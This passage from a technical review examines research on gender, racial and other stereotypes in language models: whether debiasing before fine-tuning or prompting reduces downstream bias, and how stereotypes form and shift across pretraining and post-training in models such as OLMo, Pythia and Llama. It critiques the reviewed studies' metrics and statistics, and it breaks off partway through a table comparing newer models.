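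The precision of these estimates is doubtful. The regression for the unmodified model has 140 observations, but they come from 28 occupations, each paired with five test sentences. An occupation's downstream ratio is the same in all five, so the data contain less information than 140 independent observations would.

Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the correlation between upstream and downstream bias in both tasks. Their figures support this for occupations but less clearly for toxicity. In the toxicity task, the fine-tuning data accounted for more of the variation in bias, but the upstream coefficient was 0.569 without any measure of those data and 0.568 after they added the share of each term's mentions that were toxic. With a different upstream metric, the coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer significant, so the evidence for an independent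 upstream effect depends on the upstream metric.

### A reversal of half a percent

Across all the pretrained versions in the occupation task, b₁ was −0.018. Debiasing lowered the upstream score for nurses by about 0.3. A fall of that size is associated with a rise of 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.0054 in the logarithm of the ratio, or about 0.5% in the ratio itself. Steed and colleagues call this a small increase in downstream bias.

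A rise in the ratio of female to male recognition rates helps women, but whether it increases or reduces bias depends on where the ratio starts. If the classifier recognises male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones, the ratio for surgeons is 0.769, and a 0.5% rise takes it to 0.773, slightly closer to equality. In an occupation where the ratio is 1.10, the same rise takes it to 1.106, slightly further from equality.

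The upstream score has the same ambiguity. A fall of 0.3 makes a job more neutral if the model linked it with "she", but less neutral if the model linked it with "he". Either way, the effect is tiny. At this rate, closing the gap for surgeons would require the upstream score to fall by almost 15, nearly fifty times as much as debiasing lowered it for nurses.

### A formula with its labels swapped

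Anyone who reuses the toxicity metric should check its formula. With T = 1 for a comment that a person judged toxic, and T̂ for the classifier's label, the paper prints:

bias for term i = P(T̂ = 0 | term i, T = 1) ÷ P(T̂ = 0 | T = 1)

This compares how often the classifier *misses* toxic comments. The accompanying text describes a false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, which would be:

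bias for term i = P(T̂ = 1 | term i, T = 0) ÷ P(T̂ = 1 | T = 0)

The formula as described in the text and the formula as printed can give opposite results. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of harmless comments containing "gay", compared with 10% of harmless comments overall, and misses 5% of toxic comments containing the word, compared with 20% of toxic comments overall. The formula described in the text gives 3, which indicates over-censorship, while the printed formula gives 0.25. The high bias that Steed and colleagues report for "gay" fits the description in the text, so the swapped labels are probably a misprint that didn't affect the calculations.

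### When debiasing survived fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had already found a case in which upstream debiasing helped. They also used RoBERTa, but added an intermediate stage in which they fine-tuned the model on one task while reducing its bias. They then replaced the classifier and fine-tuned the whole model on another task without debiasing.

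One method penalises the model if removing a group word, such as "Muslim", changes its prediction. The other trains a second classifier to detect an attribute such as the writer's dialect from the model's internal representations, and trains the model to make that classifier fail.

Most of the experiments concerned hate-speech detectors that wrongly flag harmless sentences about minorities. The researchers tested these detectors on 77,000 sentences built from templates and added up the differences between the false positive rate for each group word and the overall rate. Lower totals are fairer. Gab and Stormfront are the websites that supplied the posts:

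| Upstream data → downstream data | No upstream task | Upstream task without debiasing | Upstream task with debiasing | Debiasing in the downstream task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Upstream debiasing gave better results than no debiasing in all three cases, but debiasing the downstream task directly worked much better. The middle columns show how much of the gain came from the debiasing itself. In the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, the total fell by 7.8 points, but 6.0 came from training on a similar task first, and the remaining 1.8 is smaller than the variation between runs. Within Gab, where both stages used the same kind of post, debiasing accounted for 7.7 of the 11.5 points.

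Upstream debiasing worked better for dialect bias. Toxicity detectors often misclassify African American English as abusive. The researchers tested tweets in this dialect and treated them as harmless. Upstream debiasing raised accuracy on these tweets from 78.8% to 81.2%, while debiasing the downstream task directly lowered it to 77.5% or less.

Upstream debiasing did not reduce bias in coreference below the level of a model trained directly on the task. Jin and colleagues found that the directly trained model scored 8.0 points higher on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. Training on an occupation task first increased this gap to 10.5 points, and debiasing that task reduced it only to 9.3. Attempts to remove three kinds of bias at once were also unstable. With one combination of methods, five of the six coreference models were unusable.

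Jin and colleagues offer an explanation for the successes. After the model was trained with the penalty on group words, those words had little influence on its predictions. The gradient of that influence was also small, so further training was unlikely to change it much. Fine-tuning therefore started with a model that already detected hate speech without relying on group words, and the model mostly stayed that way.

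SentenceDebias, by contrast, edits the embeddings without teaching the model any task. Fine-tuning on biased labels can then rebuild the link between gender and occupation from whatever clues remain. Steed and colleagues see their results as compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, since both suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier.

### Better scores, similar decisions

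In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested three upstream debiasing methods on BERT and ALBERT: SentenceDebias, Context-debias and counterfactual data augmentation. Context-debias retrains a model so that the embeddings of words like "nurse" are at right angles to those of gendered words. Counterfactual data augmentation continues pretraining on text with the gendered words swapped.

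The researchers also built a probe to look for gender information that other metrics might miss. They trained a simple classifier to tell female words, such as "she", from male words, such as "man", by their embeddings. Then they tested whether it could predict the gender that people associate with stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "carpenter". A score of 50% would be no better than chance.

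The results for BERT on the biographies were:

| Version | SEAT effect size | Pronoun score, unsigned | Stereotypes the probe guessed | True positive rate gap | Change after swapping gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| SentenceDebias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Counterfactual data | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 0.132 | 0.047 |

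Context-debias nearly eliminated the SEAT effect but increased the pronoun score, while SentenceDebias cut the pronoun score by more than half without changing the SEAT effect. Meade and colleagues found a similar conflict in GPT-2. SentenceDebias brought the StereoSet stereotype score closer to neutral, from 62.7% to 56.1%, but raised the average absolute SEAT effect from 0.113 to 0.251, so a developer could report success or failure by choosing the metric.

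The upstream methods made little difference to the true positive rate gap, which stayed between 0.132 and 0.140. The gap varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs of the same method, so these differences are too small to interpret. Changing the fine-tuning data had a clearer effect, at least for toxic comments. Adding copies of the comments with the gendered words swapped reduced BERT's gap in false positive rates from 0.118 to 0.065, while the upstream methods left it between 0.108 and 0.128.

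The last column of the table shows how much the classifier's predicted probabilities changed when the researchers swapped the gendered words in a biography. With SentenceDebias, this change fell from 5.1 percentage points to 0.7. The classifier had almost stopped reacting to words like "she" and "he", but its true positive rate gap was the same as before. An auditor who used only this swap would therefore have called the debiasing a success. Women's and men's biographies also differ in many other words, which the swap doesn't test.

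Tokpo and colleagues also criticise the experiment by Steed and colleagues. SentenceDebias adjusts a model's output but not its inner layers, and the pronoun score depends on associations in those layers. The score can therefore fall because the method interferes with the test, even if the association remains. If they are right, the failure of SentenceDebias is weak evidence about the effect of actually removing upstream bias. Their check only partly supports the objection, because SentenceDebias also had the best result when they reversed the test and measured the probability of the stereotyped word given the gendered one. The objection doesn't apply to the classifier that skipped pretraining, which had no upstream stereotypes.

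### How an association survives a better score

Static word embeddings offer the easiest way to see why a bias can remain after its score falls. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examines two methods for removing gender from these embeddings. Both define a word's bias as its position along a "gender direction", which runs from the embedding of "she" to that of "he". One method sets this position to zero for words such as "nurse" that shouldn't have a gender. The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can then delete.

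A small invented example shows what these methods leave behind. Each word has two coordinates, and the first is its position along the gender direction:

| Word | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Receptionist | (−0.5, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| Mechanic | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| Carpenter | (0.5, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |

All four words are now neutral by the official definition. But "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "mechanic", and the second coordinate still separates jobs people associate with women from those they associate with men.

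Gonen and Goldberg found this pattern in real embeddings. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half in each direction, and clustered the debiased versions into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original direction of bias with 92.5% accuracy for one debiasing method and 85.6% for the other. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words then predicted the original direction of bias for 4,000 more with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively.

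"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argues that associations among stereotyped words matter more for decisions than the link between "nurse" and "she". Suppose an employer has mostly hired men, and a developer trains a résumé classifier on those decisions. The classifier can learn to mark down a few words that are common in women's résumés and then generalise to words with similar embeddings, without ever using a pronoun. Debiasing along the gender direction would leave many of these clues in place.

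The experiment shows that the information is available, but not that a classifier will use it. Some of the clustering is also legitimate, because words like "nurse" and "caregiver" are close in meaning. Erasing every resemblance between jobs that women often do would make the embeddings less useful for telling those jobs apart. The tests used words with extreme biases, so more typical words may be harder to sort.

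Tokpo and colleagues' results suggest that the same thing happens in BERT. After SentenceDebias, the probe's predictions had very low confidence, but they matched the stereotyped gender almost as often as before. A weak signal in the right direction is enough for a classifier because fine-tuning can amplify it.

### Teaching a generative model to balance its answers

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, which first appeared in 2025, reports better results with newer models. Its authors fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 with a method they call Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU). The training data are questions about money with two possible answers, such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, women or men. The method minimises a total of four terms:

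total loss = −λ₁ × L(unlearn) + λ₂ × L(learn) + λ₃ × L(gap) + λ₄ × L(norm)

- L(unlearn) is −log p(stereotyped answer). Because of the minus sign before λ₁, training makes this answer less likely.
- L(learn) is −log p(anti-stereotyped answer), so training makes that answer more likely.
- L(gap) is the square of the difference between the two probabilities.
- L(norm) measures how far the model's predictions on neutral questions have moved from the original model's, which discourages unrelated changes.

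The λs are weights that the researchers choose. The gap term is there to stop the method from replacing one stereotype with its opposite. Ordinary concept unlearning, which lacks this term, did exactly that in two models. The table gives the average probability of the stereotyped answer, as a share of the two answers' combined probability, so 50% is neutral:

| Model | Original | Ordinary unlearning | FACU |
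|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 78.0% | 69.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 80.7% | 0.0% | 45.4% |
| Phi-3 | 70.9% | 0.8% | 48.6% |

FACU brought all three models close to neutral, though Gemma and Phi lean slightly against the stereotype. The gap between the two answers also shrank on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks not used for training. On CrowS-Pairs, it fell from 0.62 to 0.43 for Llama but only from 0.63 to 0.60 for Phi.

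The gap term makes a reversal less likely but can't rule it out. Its penalty can't exceed λ₃, whereas the reward for pushing the stereotyped answer's probability towards zero has no limit. The balance therefore also depends on the learning rate and the weights, which the researchers chose to minimise the gap on separate validation questions. Not every term is necessary in every model, since Gemma's gap was 0.092 with the full method but 0.074 with L(learn) alone.

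### From loan questions to credit decisions

The researchers then tested whether the balanced models made fairer predictions on three standard datasets. The models had to predict whether a person in Utah census records has a job (ACS Employment), whether someone earns more than $50,000 (Adult), and whether a borrower is a good risk (German Credit). The researchers turned each record into text. In one setup, they trained a simple classifier on the fixed model's embeddings. In the other, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

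They calculated three gaps between women and men, in accuracy, in positive predictions (demographic parity) and in error rates (equalised odds). With three models and three datasets, that makes 27 comparisons for each way of using the models. FACU improved 24 of the 27 with fixed embeddings and 23 with LoRA. The demographic parity gaps with LoRA were:

| Model | ACS Employment, before → after | Adult, before → after | German Credit, before → after |
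|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Phi-3 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

The improvements are frequent but mostly small. FACU cut the upstream gap by 85% to 93%, but the demographic parity gap on Adult fell by only 2% to 3%. The labels probably explain much of this. More men than women in the dataset earn over $50,000, so an accurate classifier will predict high incomes for men more often, regardless of any bias it has about women and loans.

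The changes on German Credit are larger but mixed. Phi's gap halved, Llama's more than doubled, and Gemma's embeddings gave worse results on all three metrics. The worse results could come from removing an upstream bias that was offsetting a bias in the labels, or from chance, because the dataset has only 1,000 records. The LoRA classifiers were also poor at the task, with accuracies between 64% and 68%. Since 70% of the borrowers are good risks, a program that always answered "good" would have been more accurate and would have had no demographic parity gap.

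Demographic parity and equalised odds improved significantly with LoRA in a sign test across the nine combinations of model and dataset (p = 0.019 for each), but accuracy parity did not (p = 0.089). The test counts how many gaps shrank but doesn't measure by how much. It also treats the nine results as independent, although the three models share the same data.

A more serious limitation is that the study did not control for the extra training. The researchers compared FACU with the original models, but not with models trained a similar amount on the same questions without the fairness terms. Jin and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and in one experiment the extra training accounted for most of their apparent gain. The FACU researchers do not claim a direct link, and they say their results do not show that downstream fairness rises steadily as upstream bias falls.

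Upstream and downstream fixes sometimes worked better together. With Llama's fixed embeddings, the demographic parity gap on ACS Employment was 0.084. FACU reduced it to 0.071, and adding training records with the gender swapped reduced it to 0.080. Using both reduced it to 0.014, and the other two models had similar results. This suggests that the two methods removed different sources of the gap, or that the balanced model made better use of the swapped records.

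### Prompting the same model

*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) tested bias transfer under prompting in four models: two versions of Llama 3 and one each of Falcon and Mistral. The task was to identify whom a pronoun refers to in WinoBias sentences. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose that occupation for "he" than for "she".

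The researchers measured this both from the model's next-word probabilities and from its answers to multiple-choice questions. The correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 in every model, and it stayed above 0.9 when the researchers told the models either to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. These instructions changed the size of the bias modestly. In Llama 3 8B, the average difference between pronouns was 27.8 percentage points with a neutral prompt, 25.8 with the egalitarian prompt and 32.8 with the misogynistic one.

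In *Bias after Prompting*, largely the same team extended the work to other groups. Correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The models in the main experiments had already been post-trained, so the team also prompted two base models and found correlations of at least 0.96. Post-training hardly changed the pattern of bias. The correlation between the base and post-trained versions of Mistral was 0.99, although the average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points.

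These correlations are much higher than any researchers have found with fine-tuning, clearly in part because the metrics match. But the match is so close that "transfer" may be too strong a word. Both measurements use the same model, sentences and occupations, and only the format of the question differs. A high correlation therefore shows that the model answers consistently across formats, but not whether a model whose pronoun choices are biased would also make biased loan decisions.

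A high correlation is also compatible with a large change in bias. In Llama 3 70B, the average fell from 22.0 points with next-word probabilities to 9.9 with multiple-choice questions, although the correlation was 0.94. (For multiple-choice questions without worked examples in the prompt, the published results for Mistral 7B are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in all eight columns, in both papers, which looks like a copying error.)

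Neither paper tested a model with fairer pretraining, so neither can show that it would help, and *Bias after Prompting* explicitly makes no claim about causes. Its prompt experiments, which left the model's weights unchanged, provide some evidence against a fixed link between upstream and downstream bias. When the researchers began each prompt with a few sentences of reversed stereotypes, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, Llama 3 8B's correlation dropped from 0.98 to −0.47 and its average bias from 27.8 to 9.3 points. A stronger version, with "all" in place of "most", gave a correlation of −0.62 but a larger average bias of 18.1 points.

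The stronger version also reversed the correlation in Llama 3 70B and Mistral, but only lowered Falcon's from 0.97 to 0.87. Methods that asked Llama 3 8B to reconsider its answers slightly increased its bias. The researchers conclude that fairer pretraining is the more dependable remedy, which is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it. In a preliminary experiment that went beyond prompts, they adjusted the most biased attention heads (the parts of a model that relate words to one another), and this partly reduced the bias.

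### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Upstream change | Adaptation | Upstream and downstream tests | Downstream effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | Noise, no pretraining, edited embeddings | Full fine-tuning | Same occupations or identity terms, different metrics | Little for occupations, some for toxicity |
| Jin and colleagues | Debiasing during an earlier task | Full fine-tuning | Mostly similar tasks | Often fairer, with exceptions |
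| Tokpo and colleagues | Three debiasing methods | Full fine-tuning | Different metrics | No consistent change in error gaps |
| *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* | Balanced answers to questions about money | Fixed embeddings or LoRA | Related topics, different metrics | Frequent but mostly small gains |
| Mackraz and colleagues, *Bias after Prompting* | None in the main experiments | Prompting | Same sentences and metric | Strong correlation, no test of cause |

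The method of adaptation may affect whether upstream changes survive. Prompting keeps every weight, and LoRA keeps the original ones, so both give those changes a better chance. But keeping the weights fixed doesn't guarantee that debiasing will carry over. When Jin and colleagues froze the debiased model and trained only a new classifier on top, the total bias on template sentences fell from 12.2 to 7.8 in one experiment and rose from 6.9 to 8.2 in another. They suspect that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and relies on crude clues.

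Mismatched metrics can't explain all of the results either. In the occupation task, Steed and colleagues measured gender bias in the same 28 jobs upstream and downstream, and still found that changing bias upstream had almost no effect downstream. Conversely, the loan questions used for FACU have little in common with predicting who has a job in Utah, yet most of the gaps shrank.

The kind of bias may matter more. A hate-speech detector can be unfair because of a few words, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and a developer can list those words and train the model to ignore them. Gender in a biography is spread over hundreds of words, none of which is decisive, as Gonen and Goldberg found for embeddings. This would explain why, in Steed and colleagues' work, pretraining affected bias in toxicity detection but not in occupation classification. It also fits Jin and colleagues' finding that penalizing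 particular words worked for hate speech and dialect but not for gender.

The amount of fine-tuning data could matter too. Steed and colleagues trained on more than 300,000 biographies, plenty to teach a model new associations, while a prompt contains a hundred examples at most. But in their toxicity experiment, a small number of comments mentioning a term like "gay" was enough to give a model without pretraining the same biases as the pretrained one. None of these studies varied only the size of the fine-tuning set. A direct test would fine-tune an original model and a debiased copy on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the same biographies, and record the size at which their gender gaps become the same.

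## Studies that follow one model through its training stages

Researchers can trace where a bias comes from more directly by testing copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Most companies publish only the finished model, so researchers rely on open families such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers also release the intermediate copies. Two studies from late 2026 took this approach and seem to disagree. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes form early in pretraining and change little in post-training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that every stage of post-training made a model more likely to portray a worker as a woman.

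### When stereotypes appear

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints on StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. The table gives the CrowS-Pairs stereotype scores of the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about one billion parameters:

| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
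| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% | 40.9% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 41.4% | 40.9% |
| After preference optimization | 59.9% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 43.2% | 41.9% |
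| Finished model | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% | 40.9% |

The researchers place the sharpest rise in the first 6.8% of pretraining. About two thirds of the overall increase had happened by 0.5% of pretraining, and about nine tenths by 2%. The finished model preferred the stereotype in 1,001 of the 1,677 pairs, the same number as at the end of pretraining.

The top row shows that the neutral value of 50% can mislead. A model with random weights scored the stereotyped sentence higher in only 21% of the religion pairs, and an untrained Pythia model did so in 27%. The likely cause is the scoring method, which divides each sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes. An untrained model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) roughly the same probability, so the sentence with fewer tokens for its length scores higher. The finished model's 44% for religion is more than double its starting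 score, even though it looks like a slight preference against stereotypes when compared with 50%.

This may also explain a contradiction between the two benchmarks. Ten Pythia models differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Their religion scores ranged from 35% to 41% on CrowS-Pairs and from 61% to 70% on StereoSet, so all ten were below 50% on the first benchmark and above it on the second.

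To find out where the preferences came from, the researchers compared them with the text the models had trained on. They measured how strongly two words go together with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u and v near each other) ÷ (P(u) × P(v))]

PMI is 0 if two words appear near each other (here, within 40 words) as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. For the sentence about Italy being full of lazy or diligent people, the researchers subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy". They then checked whether the models preferred the stereotype more on items where this difference was larger, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no such relationship before training, but it became significant by step 2,000, about 0.1% of the way through pretraining for OLMo 2, and stayed roughly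 stable afterwards.

This is good evidence that the models pick up stereotypes from words that occur together, since text is all they have to learn from. Across the first ten checkpoints of the main OLMo 2 run, the stereotype score also had a correlation of 0.96 with a measure of how well the model predicts the last word of a passage. This is weaker evidence, because nearly everything a model learns improves quickly at first and then levels off, so two unrelated abilities could correlate just as strongly.

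### What the seed and the data change

Changing only the random seed had little effect on the Pythia models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores, which ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. But scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. That category has only 72 pairs, so that range amounts to 14 pairs. The seeds with the most neutral scores also differed between benchmarks, so a developer can't reliably reduce bias by training several models and keeping the best one.

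Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models trained on different selections of text. Their overall scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. Keeping only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational produced the lowest CrowS-Pairs score, 7.2 points below the unfiltered collection, but lowered the StereoSet score by only 1.9 points. A different quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

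Removing Reddit moved race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks but hardly changed the overall scores. The overall CrowS-Pairs score rose by 0.1 points and the StereoSet score fell by 0.6, both well within the margin of error. The race changes could also be noise, because there was only one model for each selection of text. In the seed experiment, which used smaller models, race scores differed by up to 6.7 points on CrowS-Pairs and 4.3 on StereoSet with no change to the text.

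### What post-training leaves in place

OLMo 2's overall score stayed stable because changes in individual categories almost cancelled out. Between the end of mid-training and the finished model, the number of stereotyped choices fell by 19 for race and 7 for sexual orientation, but rose by 11 for gender and 10 for nationality. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

A stereotype score only counts a model's preferences, so Yahia and colleagues also measured how strong they were, using the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. They compared small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 before and after post-training, for gender, race and profession. The stereotype became stronger, by a statistically clear margin, for gender in OLMo 2 (8%) and for profession in OLMo 2 (14%) and Qwen2.5 (10%). The other six changes could be chance,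 including a slight fall in the average for race in all three models.

The researchers then looked for the stereotype inside the models with a technique called activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, and record its internal activity and its preference between them.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the word for the group, such as "Italy". The preference usually weakens.
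3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the original activity at one word and one layer. If much of the preference returns, that activity helps to cause it.

In a further test, they took the activity for step 3 from the other version of the model, putting the base model's activity into the post-trained model or the reverse. At the first layer, where they published exact comparisons, the share of the preference that returned was within 2.4 percentage points of the share that returned with the model's own activity. Post-training had evidently changed the models' internal representation of these stereotypes very little.

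That result is less surprising given that post-training had hardly changed the weights. The typical cosine similarity between the weights before and after was 0.995 for OLMo 2 and above 0.98 for the other two models. Heavier post-training could have a larger effect.

### Imagining a worker

Gadhia and colleagues studied stories instead of sentence probabilities. They prompted four versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to write about people in 15 occupations, without stating the person's gender. The versions were the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. A separate language model labelled each worker in the 9,600 stories as male, female or neither. On another set of stories, whose prompts stated the gender, 90.5% of its labels were correct.

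The researchers compared the versions by their odds of writing about a woman, meaning the number of stories about women divided by the number about men:

| Version | Odds ratio against the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After preference optimization | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

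With an odds ratio of 3.14, an occupation that the base model split evenly between women and men would become 76% women.

The post-trained versions fairly clearly wrote about women more often than the base model did, but the reason is less clear. A base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a first-person description that ended with the opening words of a story, while they instructed the other versions to write one. Some of the jump from the base model to supervised fine-tuning could therefore come from the difference in prompts. The three post-trained versions shared a prompt, and the odds of writing about women rose by a factor of only 1.36 from the first to the last. The intervals are wide and overlap, so it is also uncertain whether each later stage added to the effect.

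The surplus of women also predates post-training. In a preliminary test of 84 occupations, the base model overrepresented women relative to the US labour force in nearly all of them. The fine-tuning data doesn't obviously explain the surplus either. Words for women and girls were 7.7% more common in it than words for men and boys, but most of the text that mentioned the 15 occupations described men.

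Occupation affected the character's gender far more than the training stage did. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the base model's stereotypes persist, but their regression can't test this because it assumes that each stage changes the odds by the same factor in every occupation. The rates for individual occupations are better evidence, since the most male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to get a female character.

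Another part of the study did find a reversal. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women were more varied in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had little effect on the variety of those about women. The published coefficients imply that, after post-training, the stories about women were less varied than those about men, by 0.44 to 0.50 standard deviations. A model can therefore write about women more often and still portray them more uniformly.

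### How both findings can be true

Suppose that post-training makes a model more inclined to imagine a woman by the same amount in every job. The natural scale for this is the logarithm of the odds, because a constant odds ratio adds a constant to it. Adding 1 multiplies the odds by 2.72, which is close to the 2.77 for preference optimization. The jobs and starting shares in this illustration are invented:

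| Job | Women before | Women after | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 12% | 27% | −1.99 | −0.99 |
| Journalist | 50% | 73% | 0 | 1 |
| Nurse | 88% | 95% | 1.99 | 2.99 |

The overall balance has shifted from even to a clear surplus of women, but the order of the jobs is the same. The gap between carpenters and nurses is still 3.98 in log-odds. In percentage points it has shrunk from 76 to 68, so a researcher who used percentages could report that stereotyping had fallen.

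A stereotype score could miss this shift completely. For example, a benchmark might test only whether the model prefers a male carpenter and a female nurse. The model has both preferences before and after the change, so it would score 100% each time. StereoSet's gender items are even less sensitive to the shift, because the options usually describe the same group. An item that tests whether the model prefers to describe girls as "soft" or "determined" doesn't measure how often it would write about a girl.

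The two studies are therefore compatible, but that doesn't prove both patterns occur in the same model. Yahia and colleagues tested OLMo 2, Gadhia and colleagues tested OLMo 3, and neither team ran the other's test.

### From the training text to the finished model

In an earlier study of the first OLMo model, *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, the model's three-trillion-token training corpus, for 220 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in the sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had three versions of the model write more than three million texts about the same occupations.

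The table shows how far women's share of the gendered texts was above or below their share in Dolma, in percentage points:

| Sector | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5 | +32 | +52 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7 | +21 | +51 |
| Cleaning | +3 | +11 | +29 |
| Construction | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |

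The base model mostly exaggerated the shortage of women in its training text, and the post-trained versions reversed that shortage in many sectors. Construction and repair changed least and remained associated with men.

This pattern is less regular than the invented example. In Dolma, women's share was roughly 19% in architecture and 13% in construction. After preference optimization, it was about 70% in architecture but only 23% in construction. A constant shift in log-odds would have kept the two shares much closer together. Post-training seems to have changed some stereotypes much more than others, and the final shares correlated only weakly to moderately with the training text.

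Thaler and colleagues scored each source by its average distance from an even split between women and men, regardless of which gender was in the majority. Dolma scored 0.25, the base model 0.35 and the final model 0.25. By this measure Dolma and the final model look equally biased, although men dominate in Dolma and women dominate most occupations in the final model.

The fine-tuning data are puzzling in the same way as OLMo 3's, because 61% of the gendered words that appeared with occupations were male. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the preference data, which pair better answers with worse ones, may explain the result. Both kinds of answer contained more male words than female ones, but the imbalance was smaller in the better answers (12.8%) than in the worse ones (20.4%), so a model that learns from the contrast could still move towards women. They did not retrain the model to test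 this explanation. They also gave the base model different prompts from the other two versions, so some of the difference between the versions may come from the wording.

The two base models also differ, with the first OLMo writing about too few women compared with the labour force and OLMo 3 about too many. Both the training data and the test changed between them. Gadhia and colleagues asked for a personal story and suggested filling in details such as the person's name and gender. Thaler and colleagues used openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and discarded every text without gendered words.

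The ten finished models that Chen and colleagues tested show the same combination of a female surplus and a stereotyped order of occupations. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The models' tau ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, and from 0.34 to 0.66 with real employment. Llama 3.2's tau values mean that its stories put about 85% of pairs in the same order as the ratings and about 82% in the same order as employment.

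The fit to the stereotypes is closer by only 0.03 to 0.12 in tau, depending on the model. People's ratings resemble real employment, so it is hard to tell which one the models reflect.

### How the answer depends on the question

Even in a finished model, the direction of a bias can depend on how a researcher asks about it. Using the word-association test described earlier, Bai and colleagues found strong implicit stereotypes in models that showed little or no bias when tested openly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. When models read text in African American English, they described the speaker more negatively and suggested less prestigious jobs than when they read the same content in standard American English. When asked directly about Black people, the more heavily post-trained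 models gave much more favourable descriptions.

Both studies concern models that newer ones have replaced. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven more recent models on nine kinds of bias, including caste, religion and accent. They used seven tasks, which they classified by how obviously each one tests for bias. The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype:

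| Task | Classification | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing who gets a role or resource | Explicit | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Judging which of two sentences is more plausible | Explicit | 0.16 | 0.70 |
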